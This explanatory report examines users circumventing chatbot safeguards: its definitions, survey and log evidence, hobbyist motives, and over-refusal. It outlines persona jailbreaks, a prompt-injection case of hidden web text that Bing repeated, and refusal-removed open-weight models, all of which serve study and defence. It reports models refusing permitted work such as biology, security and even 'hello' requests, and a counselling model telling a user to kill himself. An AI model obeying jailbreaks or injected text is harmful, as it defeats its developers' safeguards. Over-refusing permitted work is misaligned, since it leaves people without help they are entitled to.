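# Why users get around chatbot safeguards, how they do it, and what follows

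## What are a chatbot's safeguards, and what counts as getting around them?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write replies. The companies behind these products restrict help with weapons, fraud and sexual content, among other things, and set how the chatbot handles contested subjects such as party politics. A safeguard is any measure that limits what a chatbot will say or do. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of a partial refusal. A user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model declines to help with the signature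 but offers help with an appeal.

Many users try to get past such limits. Circumvention is a user's deliberate attempt to get output or behaviour that the safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak is circumvention through what the user writes to the chatbot, without changing the model. In practice, circumvention is hard to distinguish from permitted use, because companies let users change much of a chatbot's behaviour and chatbots sometimes refuse requests that their makers' rules allow (an over-refusal).

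### From phones to chatbots

The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from mobile phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background image or install pirated software, according to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) traces the practice to the phone phreaking of the 1950s, when hobbyists learned to manipulate telephone networks.

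OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon posted many screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Many early jailbreaks were persona prompts, which asked the chatbot to play a character supposedly exempt from the rules. By early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website where visitors posted such prompts and voted on them. Metz describes a range of purposes. Albert had obtained directions for building weapons, and also what he thought were better imitations of Hemingway. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of a basketball tournament, which it had declined to do.

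Jailbreaking a phone had required specialised knowledge, but Inie and colleagues point out that ordinary language was enough to jailbreak a chatbot. The 28 people they interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 included research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

### The layers of safeguards

Companies stack several safeguards on top of each other because each of them lets something through.

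Safety training shapes the model itself. After a model has learned to continue text, the company fine-tunes it, or trains it further on chosen examples, to answer in conversation and decline certain requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both write down the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude and has a crucial role in training. OpenAI ranks instructions from highest to lowest priority: its fixed rules, its system messages, app developers' instructions, users' requests and, last, guidelines that anyone can change.

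A trained model can judge a request in context, for example by explaining a piece of extremist propaganda to a student but declining to write a recruiting pamphlet. Training makes such behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that no training covers every case that comes up in use, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models for compliance with their developers' written rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Each company's own model did the grading, and both models are now old; OpenAI reports broad improvement in its models since. A model also has little information beyond the conversation,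 so it can rarely determine who is asking or how the answer will be used.

Before the user writes anything, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider or from the developer of an app. A shop can use it to tell its customer-service chatbot not to grant refunds. The provider can change it quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI made one model's default personality more conversational by updating the system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A system prompt can also give the model a political viewpoint. OpenAI lets a developer instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user of that app may never learn of the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, the company has promised not to use system messages to compromise objectivity. Because the model reads the system prompt as text, just as it reads the user's messages, the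 prompt works only as well as training has taught the model to rank it above them.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check the user's message, the model's reply or both. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that automated classifiers look for violations in real time alongside human reviewers. The classifiers can block a reply, and Anthropic can also adjust Claude's instructions during a conversation. Because a filter does not depend on the model's judgement, it can catch a reply that safety training failed to prevent. It can also block legitimate work, since a security researcher and a criminal may ask for much the same thing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not in itself indicate a violation, and it lets people in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, apply for adjusted safeguards.

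Account rules apply to the person. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards"; users who do so may lose access, but they can appeal. Anthropic may warn users, limit their service, or suspend or close their accounts, and it forbids banned users from returning through another account. The index of its *Safeguards* help pages also lists identity and age checks. Account rules can cover misuse that no single reply reveals. OpenAI gives the examples of spam and scams, where the violation lies in how people use the text afterwards, so the company deals with it mainly outside the model. Penalties usually come after the misuse, though, and only if the company notices it.

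### Where a user can act

A user who wants a chatbot to behave differently can change what they say to it, adjust its settings, alter the model's weights, or use a different service.

Jailbreaks happen in the conversation, where the user can reword a request, disguise its purpose, add context or argue. Every layer of safeguards stays in place.

ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, according to OpenAI. They can also save custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and developers can write their own system prompts. None of these options overrides the provider's fixed rules. If a user fills the custom instructions with text meant to defeat those rules, the attempt still counts as circumvention, even though the settings page is open to everyone.

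A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its replies. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, but anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise models on their own infrastructure. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, they write the system prompt, no company filter checks the replies, and there is no account to suspend. The only safeguard left is the model's safety training, which further fine-tuning can weaken. The result is a refusal-removed model, which publishers often advertise as "uncensored".

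Lastly, a user whom one chatbot refuses can put the same question to a competitor's chatbot or to an app with looser instructions. OpenAI relies on this to some extent, since it gives developers wide latitude in the belief that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. Switching is not circumvention, even if the user ends up with the same text, because it leaves the original safeguards unchanged.

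### Steering, prompt injection and red teaming

Steering means changing a chatbot's tone, role or viewpoint in ways the provider allows, so it does not circumvent a safeguard. OpenAI treats much of its models' behaviour as a default, a best guess for users who have expressed no preference. Users can change the tone, depth, format and point of view within safety limits. For example, a model should comply when a user asks for a roast, despite a default against abuse, or for a one-sided argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys.

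In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a file. The user is often the victim. One of OpenAI's examples is an advertisement posted as a blog comment, with a line telling any language model that the comment is not spam. OpenAI wants its models to treat such text as information and ignore any commands in it, unless a user or developer has given it authority. Riedl showed in 2023 how easily a chatbot could pick up planted text. Metz reports that he added a false detail about himself to his own web page, invisible to human visitors, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it a day or two later. Anthropic lists prompt injection with jailbreaking among the things users may not do, whereas Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, separate the two because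 a user can pass on a malicious file without knowing it but pushes against a refusal on purpose.

Red teaming is attacking a system to find and report its weaknesses. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy. The companies distinguish it from circumvention by whether the tester has permission. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization" and runs a bounty programme for people who find safety flaws in its models. Practitioners have used the term more loosely. Inie and colleagues define it as a non-malicious search for a model's limits whose results people share with their peers, and their definition does not require an invitation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also used the term broadly in a 2023 post that Metz quotes, writing, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". But the company's current usage policies prohibit "unsolicited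 safety testing". A hobbyist who probes ChatGPT uninvited and publishes the results could thus meet Inie and colleagues' definition of a red teamer while breaking OpenAI's rules.

### One speech for a debate class

OpenAI allows a student to ask ChatGPT for a debate-class speech on why a certain candidate deserves to win the next election. The Model Spec permits persuasive political writing for a broad audience, and OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* permits help with remarks that a person will deliver. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the version cited here, and the release notes list no change to the political rules.

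The answer changes if the speech targets particular listeners. OpenAI forbids content that aims to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group, such as a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities or posts that use economic anxieties to stir up Britons aged 18 to 25. If the teacher has asked for a speech that exploits the worries of first-time voters, the student's request probably falls under the ban, even though the exercise is harmless. The model should then decline the targeting and offer a general speech, which the student can accept without getting around any safeguard.

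The student might instead pose as one of those voters and ask the chatbot to change his mind. OpenAI anticipated this with an example in which a 41-year-old father of two daughters, who is leaning towards one candidate, asks the model to argue him out of it. The model should give him general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the target. A father who is telling the truth doesn't get tailored arguments either, since the model cannot distinguish him from an impostor.

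Over-refusal produces another kind of workaround. The chatbot refuses to write the plain speech, even though OpenAI's rules allow it, so the student explains that the speech is for a class, asks again and gets it.

A campaign that later uses ChatGPT to help adapt the speech into mass emails or social media posts violates the campaigning restrictions, even if each request looks innocent on its own.

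### Broad and narrow definitions

Whether the student with the mistaken refusal was "jailbreaking" depends on the definition. Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. In a survey of British adults, they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused the respondent a task, and then whether the respondent had tried to make it produce something it had at first refused. They asked about behaviour because people may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing it, but the first volunteers to test the questionnaire still found the jailbreaking questions unclear. About a quarter of regular users had tried to get around a refusal, often out of curiosity or for fun, and Grosse and Ebert doubt that security is the only way to look at jailbreaking.

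A narrow definition counts only attempts to defeat a rule. Anthropic's policy comes close to this, since it covers users who "intentionally bypass" guardrails without permission, for instance by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Read literally, though, it could also cover someone who knowingly gets past a filter that blocked a permitted request by mistake.

The two definitions part ways over the student's possible moves:

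| What the student does | Do OpenAI's rules allow the output? | Broad definition, as in the survey | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a general speech, then for a fiercer tone | Yes | Does not count | Does not count |
| Meets a mistaken refusal, explains the class and asks again | Yes | Counts | Does not count |
| Meets a correct refusal, then poses as a target voter | No | Counts | Counts |
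| Poses as a target voter from the start and meets no refusal | No | Does not count | Counts |

A survey question about what people do after a refusal counts ordinary rephrasing, and it can miss a practised user who disguises a forbidden request from the outset (last row). Its result is therefore not a count of rule-breakers or an upper limit on their number. The narrow definition is closer to what worries the companies, but it is harder to apply because it depends on what the user intended and whether the refusal was correct. Users often cannot judge whether a refusal was correct, and a company that reads the conversation afterwards has to guess what the user intended.

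## How many people try to get around safeguards, and what reasons do they give?

By mid-2024, about a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain had tried to get around a refusal, according to a survey by Grosse and Ebert that defined such attempts broadly. They said they did it for fun, to test the chatbot's limits or to find particular information. Committed hobbyists interviewed for another study gave similar reasons, but also cited worry about the technology, career ambitions and enjoyment of an audience. Neither study was well suited to finding people who mean harm.

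### The British survey

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert asked 3,270 UK adults how often they used a chatbot. They recruited them through Prolific, a service that pays people small sums to answer questionnaires. The sample matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, except that it had too few Asian people over 55. A little over a third, 1,166 people, used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed a longer questionnaire about their habits. The researchers excluded 137 who failed a quality check, later said they didn't use chatbots or rushed their answers. That left 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

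Asked about refusals, 483 people said they had never met one, 186 had met one once and 165 several times. The paper reports 338 answers to the follow-up question, which was whether they had tried to get the refused output anyway. In 107 cases the person had not tried, 114 people had tried once, and 117 had tried several times. Altogether, then, 231 people had tried, and the share this represents depends on the comparison group:

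| Comparison group | Size | Share who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| People who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up | 338 | 68% |
| People who answered the question about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| All regular users in the final sample | 906 | 25% |
| All UK adults | (extrapolated) | about 9% |

Judging by the 68% figure, most people who meet a refusal will at some point push back against one. More than half of the regular users had never met a refusal, so the survey could not show how they would have responded. If a chatbot refused more often, more of its users would probably become jailbreakers in this broad sense, although people who meet refusals may also be more likely to ask for riskier things.

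The figure for all UK adults, which Grosse and Ebert do not give, comes from multiplying the 35.7% of adults who used a chatbot weekly by the 25.5% of those users who had tried to get around safeguards. The calculation assumes that the 260 weekly users missing from the final sample behaved like the rest. It also assumes that nobody who used a chatbot less than once a week had ever tried, which makes the result too low. Recruitment probably pushes the result up, because people who sign up to answer online questionnaires are likely to be more comfortable with new software than the average adult. The data support an estimate no more precise than about one adult in ten.

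About half of the 231 had tried only once, and the 117 who had tried several times make up 13% of regular users. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what people had requested or whether they eventually got it, so the survey gives no success rate.

Some of the reported refusals may not have involved a safeguard. When Grosse and Ebert asked people how they had noticed the refusal, 199 said they had seen the chatbot's policy and 159 said the chatbot had deliberately withheld the information, but 47 mentioned an error message, which could have come from a technical fault. All the answers also depend on people's memory and honesty. The survey's anonymity should have made people more willing to admit to something slightly disreputable, but the researchers had no conversations to check the answers against.

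The 9% figure comes from one country in one summer, and newer data bear on it only indirectly. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise. It also counted any use at all, whereas Grosse and Ebert required weekly use. Still, the people who use chatbots now are a larger and probably more ordinary group than the regular users of mid-2024. If a quarter of them also push against refusals, the number of people involved has grown considerably. However, the newcomers may be less inclined to experiment, and today's chatbots do not refuse the same things as those of 2024.

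### Who tries

In Grosse and Ebert's final sample, 168 of the 520 men (32%) had tried to get around safeguards, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). Men of all ages were also much more likely to use chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment in their free time. They may therefore have run into more refusals, which would explain part of the gap. The paper does not break down refusals by gender, so it is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

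People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried to get around safeguards. The newest users and those who had used chatbots longest were also more likely to have tried, with no clear pattern in between. Age made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Grosse and Ebert then put these characteristics into a regression, a statistical model that tests how well several factors together predict an outcome. The result was not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one as strong about three times in ten (p = 0.3). They suggest that some of their measures overlapped too much, since people who were comfortable with technology in general also tended to be comfortable with chatbots, or that the questionnaire left out whatever drives the behaviour. The gender gap is too wide to be an accident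 of sampling, so the regression is only weak evidence that men and women behave alike. But it does mean that a company could not use these traits to predict which customers will push against a refusal.

### The reasons people gave

Of the 231 respondents who had tried to get around safeguards, 129 said they were exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Respondents could choose more than one reason, and slightly more than half chose each of these. Men chose information least often and women chose entertainment least often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

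The questionnaire partly explains the even split. Grosse and Ebert started with two reasons and added the third, testing boundaries, after volunteers who tried out the questions suggested it. They offered no option for objecting to a chatbot's politics or for wanting to cause harm. A fraudster who answered honestly would have ticked "specific information", as would someone who had asked an awkward but innocent question. Two people wrote in other reasons. One was writing a book with the chatbot's help and needed a gory scene. The other knew that the chatbot had misread the request and felt they were "doing nothing wrong". Both sound like cases of over-refusal, and there may be more among the 120.

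Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". That description fits the people who wanted fun or were curious about the limits, but it fits the information seekers less well because they had a practical aim and the chatbot hindered them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what caused these cases. The causes could include a deliberate limit, a chatbot that performed poorly or a user's frustration with a clumsy product.

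### Twenty-eight hobbyists and professionals

The survey shows how common the behaviour is among ordinary users, but people who do it for hours at a stretch are too rare to show up in such a sample. Inie and colleagues sought them out in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release and published their findings in PLOS ONE in January 2025. They contacted the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. They interviewed 28 people, stopping when further interviews were adding little. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, or nearly an hour per person.

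The participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking, while others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. All of them also used chatbots for other things, such as playing games, learning the vocabulary of an unfamiliar subject and finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, and they often moved between these uses and attacks without a clear break.

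Inie and colleagues sort the 28 people's motives into intrinsic ones, such as interest or enjoyment in the activity itself, and extrinsic ones, such as money or recognition. Most had mainly intrinsic motives and worked on chatbots in their own time.

Curiosity was one such motive. One participant described idly wondering whether the model would do something, then falling into a trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Others thought the models were the most interesting technology of their careers, or wanted to know what the technology would mean for them personally. A few treated the models as a new medium for art.

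Most participants did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Failed attempts could be as entertaining as successful ones. Another participant tried to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from Tolkien's novels, and Drax. The model instead wrote a scene in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, which he found funnier than the fight would have been.

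Participants also turned the activity into a game with a set target, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. One participant challenged friends and family to play. Someone playing such a game wants only to get the model to give the recipe and has no use for it, so the text of a request is a poor guide to the user's reason for making it.

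Many of the 28 participants also worried about the technology (Inie and colleagues use "many" to mean between 7 and 13). One wanted the public to see how quickly a clever opponent could get past the safeguards, because he feared that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was overconfident about controlling more powerful systems. The dangers participants mentioned most were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press attention, mattered nearly as much.

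The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some participants attacked models for a living, on a company's red team or as researchers in security and language processing, and others hoped to. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," said one, who called the answer banal. The hope was reasonable at the time because companies urgently needed people who could find holes in their models. Others wanted attention. One participant had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and said the resulting post reached 100,000 people. That request doesn't appear to break any rule, so the search for a striking result can overlap with permitted use.

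The survey and the interviews suggest two rather different groups, though people in both mentioned curiosity and fun. About half of the ordinary users who had tried to get around safeguards also wanted the information itself, a motive the enthusiasts hardly mentioned. The enthusiasts also talked about reputation, work and public safety. Grosse and Ebert did not offer these as answers in their survey, so we can't tell from these studies how many ordinary users share those concerns.

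### Communities

The hobby depends on other people. Inie and colleagues found participants swapping ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one compared the exchange to improvised theatre, in which everybody keeps adding to the same joke. They were careful to give credit. The writer of a widely read collection of examples insisted that most of them were other people's work. Only one participant recalled any negative feedback, which came from somebody who thought publicising jailbreaks would make them a craze.

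Most participants who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt, or up to a day if they meant to write about it. The companies kept updating their models, so a prompt that worked one week might fail the next, and the group always had a new puzzle to solve. Professionals followed the group's work too. A member of one company's red team had started with formal academic methods, found that they didn't suit a system that replies in text, and went back to doing what people on Twitter were doing. Red teamers from different employers shared an invitation-only Slack.

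One participant thought the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people" who were active on Twitter. The audience was much larger and kept growing. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a voting site like Alex Albert's that operated from early 2023 to 2024. Its operators posted submitted prompts after a brief check, and members voted each one up or down based on whether it worked. Members could change their votes at any time, so the ranking was a rough guide for visitors who didn't want to write their own prompts.

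*WildChat* (2024), which analyses about a million conversations recorded with their users' consent, reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in them were exact copies of prompts circulating online. A small number of people enjoy working out how to get past a safeguard, and a larger number copy their prompts for purposes the inventors never learn about. The interviews describe the inventors but give no information about the people who copy them.

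### Why the interviews turned up no malice

By their own account, none of the 28 participants wanted to hurt anyone or break the law, and Inie and colleagues made non-malicious intent part of their definition of the activity. Their method made any other finding unlikely, because they recruited people who posted their attempts in public, often under their own names or in front of colleagues. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud has good reason not to post the attempt, and would be unlikely to agree to a recorded video interview or to tell the truth in it. The researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal, and explain that they had set out to study the open sharing of jailbreaks.

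The absence of malice therefore reflects how the researchers chose their participants, and is weak evidence about users in general. Good intentions also don't guarantee a harmless outcome. One participant judged harm by whether other people were affected. He thought nobody was hurt if a private chatbot produced something rude that only the person who provoked it could see. He also described a website that produced illustrated stories for children. He had told some people that it was open to attack. They attacked it, and the site began to show pictures of beheadings.

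The hobby can also be unpleasant for the person doing it. A participant who was testing a counselling model told it about some everyday problems, and the model replied that he should probably kill himself.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, finds much talk of "Dark AI" products but interprets most of it as part of a shared subculture, with little bearing on how people commit crimes. Much of the interest seems to be play, even among people willing to be seen as criminals.

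### Motives outside the survey's list

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) draws on conversations that Korean users posted on a Reddit-like forum after trying to push a social chatbot, a program built for company and small talk, past its limits. Some of these users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it. The paper also describes a tendency among users to start sexual conversations with very humanlike chatbots or to try to "tame" them. These users are pursuing a kind of relationship with the chatbot, which neither "entertainment" nor "specific information" describes very well. Like the 28 interviewees, though, the forum users chose to show others their conversations, and the people with the most private motives probably did not.

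Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, treats jailbreaks as a form of creative resistance. The user plays dumb on purpose and puts a machine to a use its makers never intended, much as the artist Micheál O'Connell went through supermarket self-checkouts without buying anything and collected receipts to prove it. The idea fits the artists and improvisers among Inie and colleagues' participants. The paper offers little evidence that it explains why people jailbreak in general, because Keturakis studied the prompts and had no data on the people who used them. Rebellion and freedom were among the most effective themes in those prompts, which Keturakis attributes to language models copying human writing, where such stories are common. A user may therefore include such a story without believing in its message.

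### What usage logs add

Recorded conversations preserve what people typed, so they don't depend on users remembering or admitting what they did. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined six public collections into a set of 2.2 million conversations. They used software to score each message for toxicity, meaning abusive, sexual or otherwise offensive language. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages passed a threshold, and as a successful one if the chatbot's replies passed it too. By this measure, 110,229 conversations, or 5%, contained an attempt, and about a third of those attempts succeeded.

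The 5% is a share of conversations and the survey's 25% is a share of people, so both can be true. If a quarter of users each made one attempt in every hundred conversations, only 0.25% of all conversations would include an attempt.

The toxicity score is the larger problem. Creo and colleagues ignored intent because researchers cannot measure it reliably from a transcript. The score can therefore count a user who swears at the chatbot over a spreadsheet as a jailbreaker and treat one who politely asks for help with a weapon as normal. The researchers also read a sample of conversations from two events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and from a site that invited people to share their "wildest" chats. Even there, most users were asking general-knowledge questions or testing what the system could do. The true share of attempts could be higher or lower than 5%.

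The method is better at showing change over time, since it makes the same errors every month. In the WildChat conversations, which run from April 2023 to May 2024, users' messages stayed roughly as toxic throughout. The replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates. At least over that year, users did not obviously try harder to get around safeguards as the models improved.

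WildChat's users are an unusual group, however. Researchers gave them free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, in return for permission to publish what they wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that this offer may have drawn people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people especially keen to produce explicit or prohibited material. The last group would inflate any count of attempts to get around safeguards.

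It is also hard to count people in these logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops over time, used a later and larger version of WildChat and had to treat each scrambled internet address as one user, although a household can share an address and one person can have several. That version also has huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses, and the study excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that did not look like conversation.

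Other researchers deliberately remove attempts to get around safeguards from their data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat to study how conversations go wrong without anyone noticing. Before sampling, the study excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial or explicit. The exclusions made sense for its question, but they mean the results can't be used to learn how often refusals lead to a second try.

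The companies have far more data and publish little of it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reports a trial of a new filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The filter is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which unlock answers to many forbidden questions at once. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Anthropic presents the drop as an improvement because, in its view, the new filter disturbs fewer legitimate users. The drop reflects the filter's design and isn't evidence that fewer people were trying. Nor does the flag rate show how many people try, since one persistent user can set off many flags and attempts that get past the filter aren't counted.

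Records tied to accounts would allow a proper count of people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had such records for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identifies users through logins and cookies, but those records cannot be released. Even complete account records would not show the reason for each attempt, since someone who asks for a drug recipe to win a bet types much the same words as someone who wants the drug.

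## When do refusals of harmless requests lead users to work around them?

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user has an obvious reason to try again. Recent tests suggest that such over-refusal is rare on most subjects but very common in a few, such as biology and computer security. The best evidence of what users do next comes from chat logs, which show that most conversations end after a refusal and a small share turn into jailbreak attempts. The logs do not separate mistaken refusals from correct ones, so the claim that over-refusal leads users to attempt jailbreaks is plausible but only partly tested.

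### How safeguards catch harmless requests

Harmless and harmful requests often use the same words. A safeguard that reacts to the word "kill" will stop both a programmer who wants to kill a frozen program and a person who wants to kill a neighbour. XSTest, an early test of this problem, used 250 safe questions that resembled unsafe ones, and OR-Bench later used 80,000. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which gives a short history of these tests, reports that across 32 models, those with stronger safety alignment also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

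Even a reassuring phrase can lead a model to refuse. A forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, describes an informal trial in which adding that phrase to a harmless task made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, refuse more often.

A stricter safeguard blocks more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. At first it blocks 700 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or 990. The company then lowers the threshold, and the filter blocks 900 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,950. It now stops 200 more harmful requests but mistakenly refuses 3,960 more harmless ones, about 20 for each additional harmful request stopped. Harmless requests now make up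 85% of everything the filter blocks, up from 59%, because they far outnumber harmful ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the company needs a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How often current models over-refuse

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described nearly the same task but named different proteins: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, the rate for Kimi K2.6. Since a third of the requests were harmless, Kimi K2.6 must have refused more than four-fifths of the harmless ones.

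A model with a low refusal rate may also be answering requests it should decline. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost no requests, even among the 15 extra ones that Weidener and colleagues wrote so that any well-trained model should decline them. To measure judgement, the researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 did best on this measure, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on it than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest requests.

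On most other subjects, over-refusal appears to be uncommon. In tests of its own models, Anthropic found very low over-refusal rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on harmless prompts about users' wellbeing, bias and topics in its usage policy. It found that the later Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

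Fable 5 also had separate filters for biology and cybersecurity. When one of them blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which still judged the filters "quite sensitive". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports higher rates from outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw handovers on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist therefore can't judge how often the filters will interfere from an average over all sessions. These figures describe the model at its launch, and Anthropic has since released newer versions.

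### Who meets these refusals

Over-refusal most clearly affects security and life-science professionals, because their daily work uses the vocabulary of attacks and diseases. A news story, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, lists bug reports from Fable 5's customers. One could not get help editing a security architect's résumé, and another wanted to use the model for laboratory management software unrelated to research. A third reported that the filter reacted to a session containing only the word "hello!". One refusal can disrupt much of the job such users are trying to finish. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of research steps, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

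Doctors and pharmacists have a similar problem with questions about drugs. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test using prompts about controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. The test did not involve clinicians, but it suggests that how often they are refused could depend heavily on which chatbot their employer buys.

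Fiction writers, like the British user who needed a gory scene for a book, want characters who do bad things. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found that users particularly disliked refusals of prompts that a moderation tool had flagged as violent. They preferred such a refusal to another model's reply only 5% of the time. But the violent category includes more than fiction, so the figure shows at most that many users thought their violent requests were acceptable.

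Many providers deliberately restrict sexual or romantic role-play. If the rules forbid a scene, refusing it is not over-refusal, and an adult who wants it would need looser rules rather than a more accurate filter. The 42 refusals of sexual prompts in Pasch's data did as badly as refusals of violent ones, but that is a small sample. Pasch also warns that reactions to such material vary with culture and age, and that a service open to children has good reason to be stricter.

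Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and a rule change can take away something their users already had. Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in February 2023 and restored it for existing customers the following month. A customer who tries to get the old behaviour back after such a change is breaking a new rule to continue a relationship. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, names companion and role-play apps among the products for which refusals matter most, but the study's data come from general-purpose chat sites with many enthusiasts and testers, so they can't show how users attached to a companion react when it changes.

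People who raise sensitive personal matters often want advice or a conversation. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word in emotionally and ethically sensitive chats, the user either escalates or stops. The paper recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a next step. Being more permissive also carries risk. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 found few over-refusals on wellbeing but some worse replies than before in discussions of suicide and self-harm.

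### How people judge a refusal

Pasch's data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user sends a message to two models and votes for the better reply. In nearly 50,000 comparisons, ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model answered normally. Technical refusals, such as when a model had no access to live prices, won 16%.

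About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These refusals lost 55% of their comparisons, while refusals of flagged prompts lost 43%. The tool can miss harmful prompts, and a provider may forbid things the tool doesn't check for, so the 70% is not an over-refusal rate. The votes overstate how much people mind a refusal in ordinary use, where they don't see a second reply beside it.

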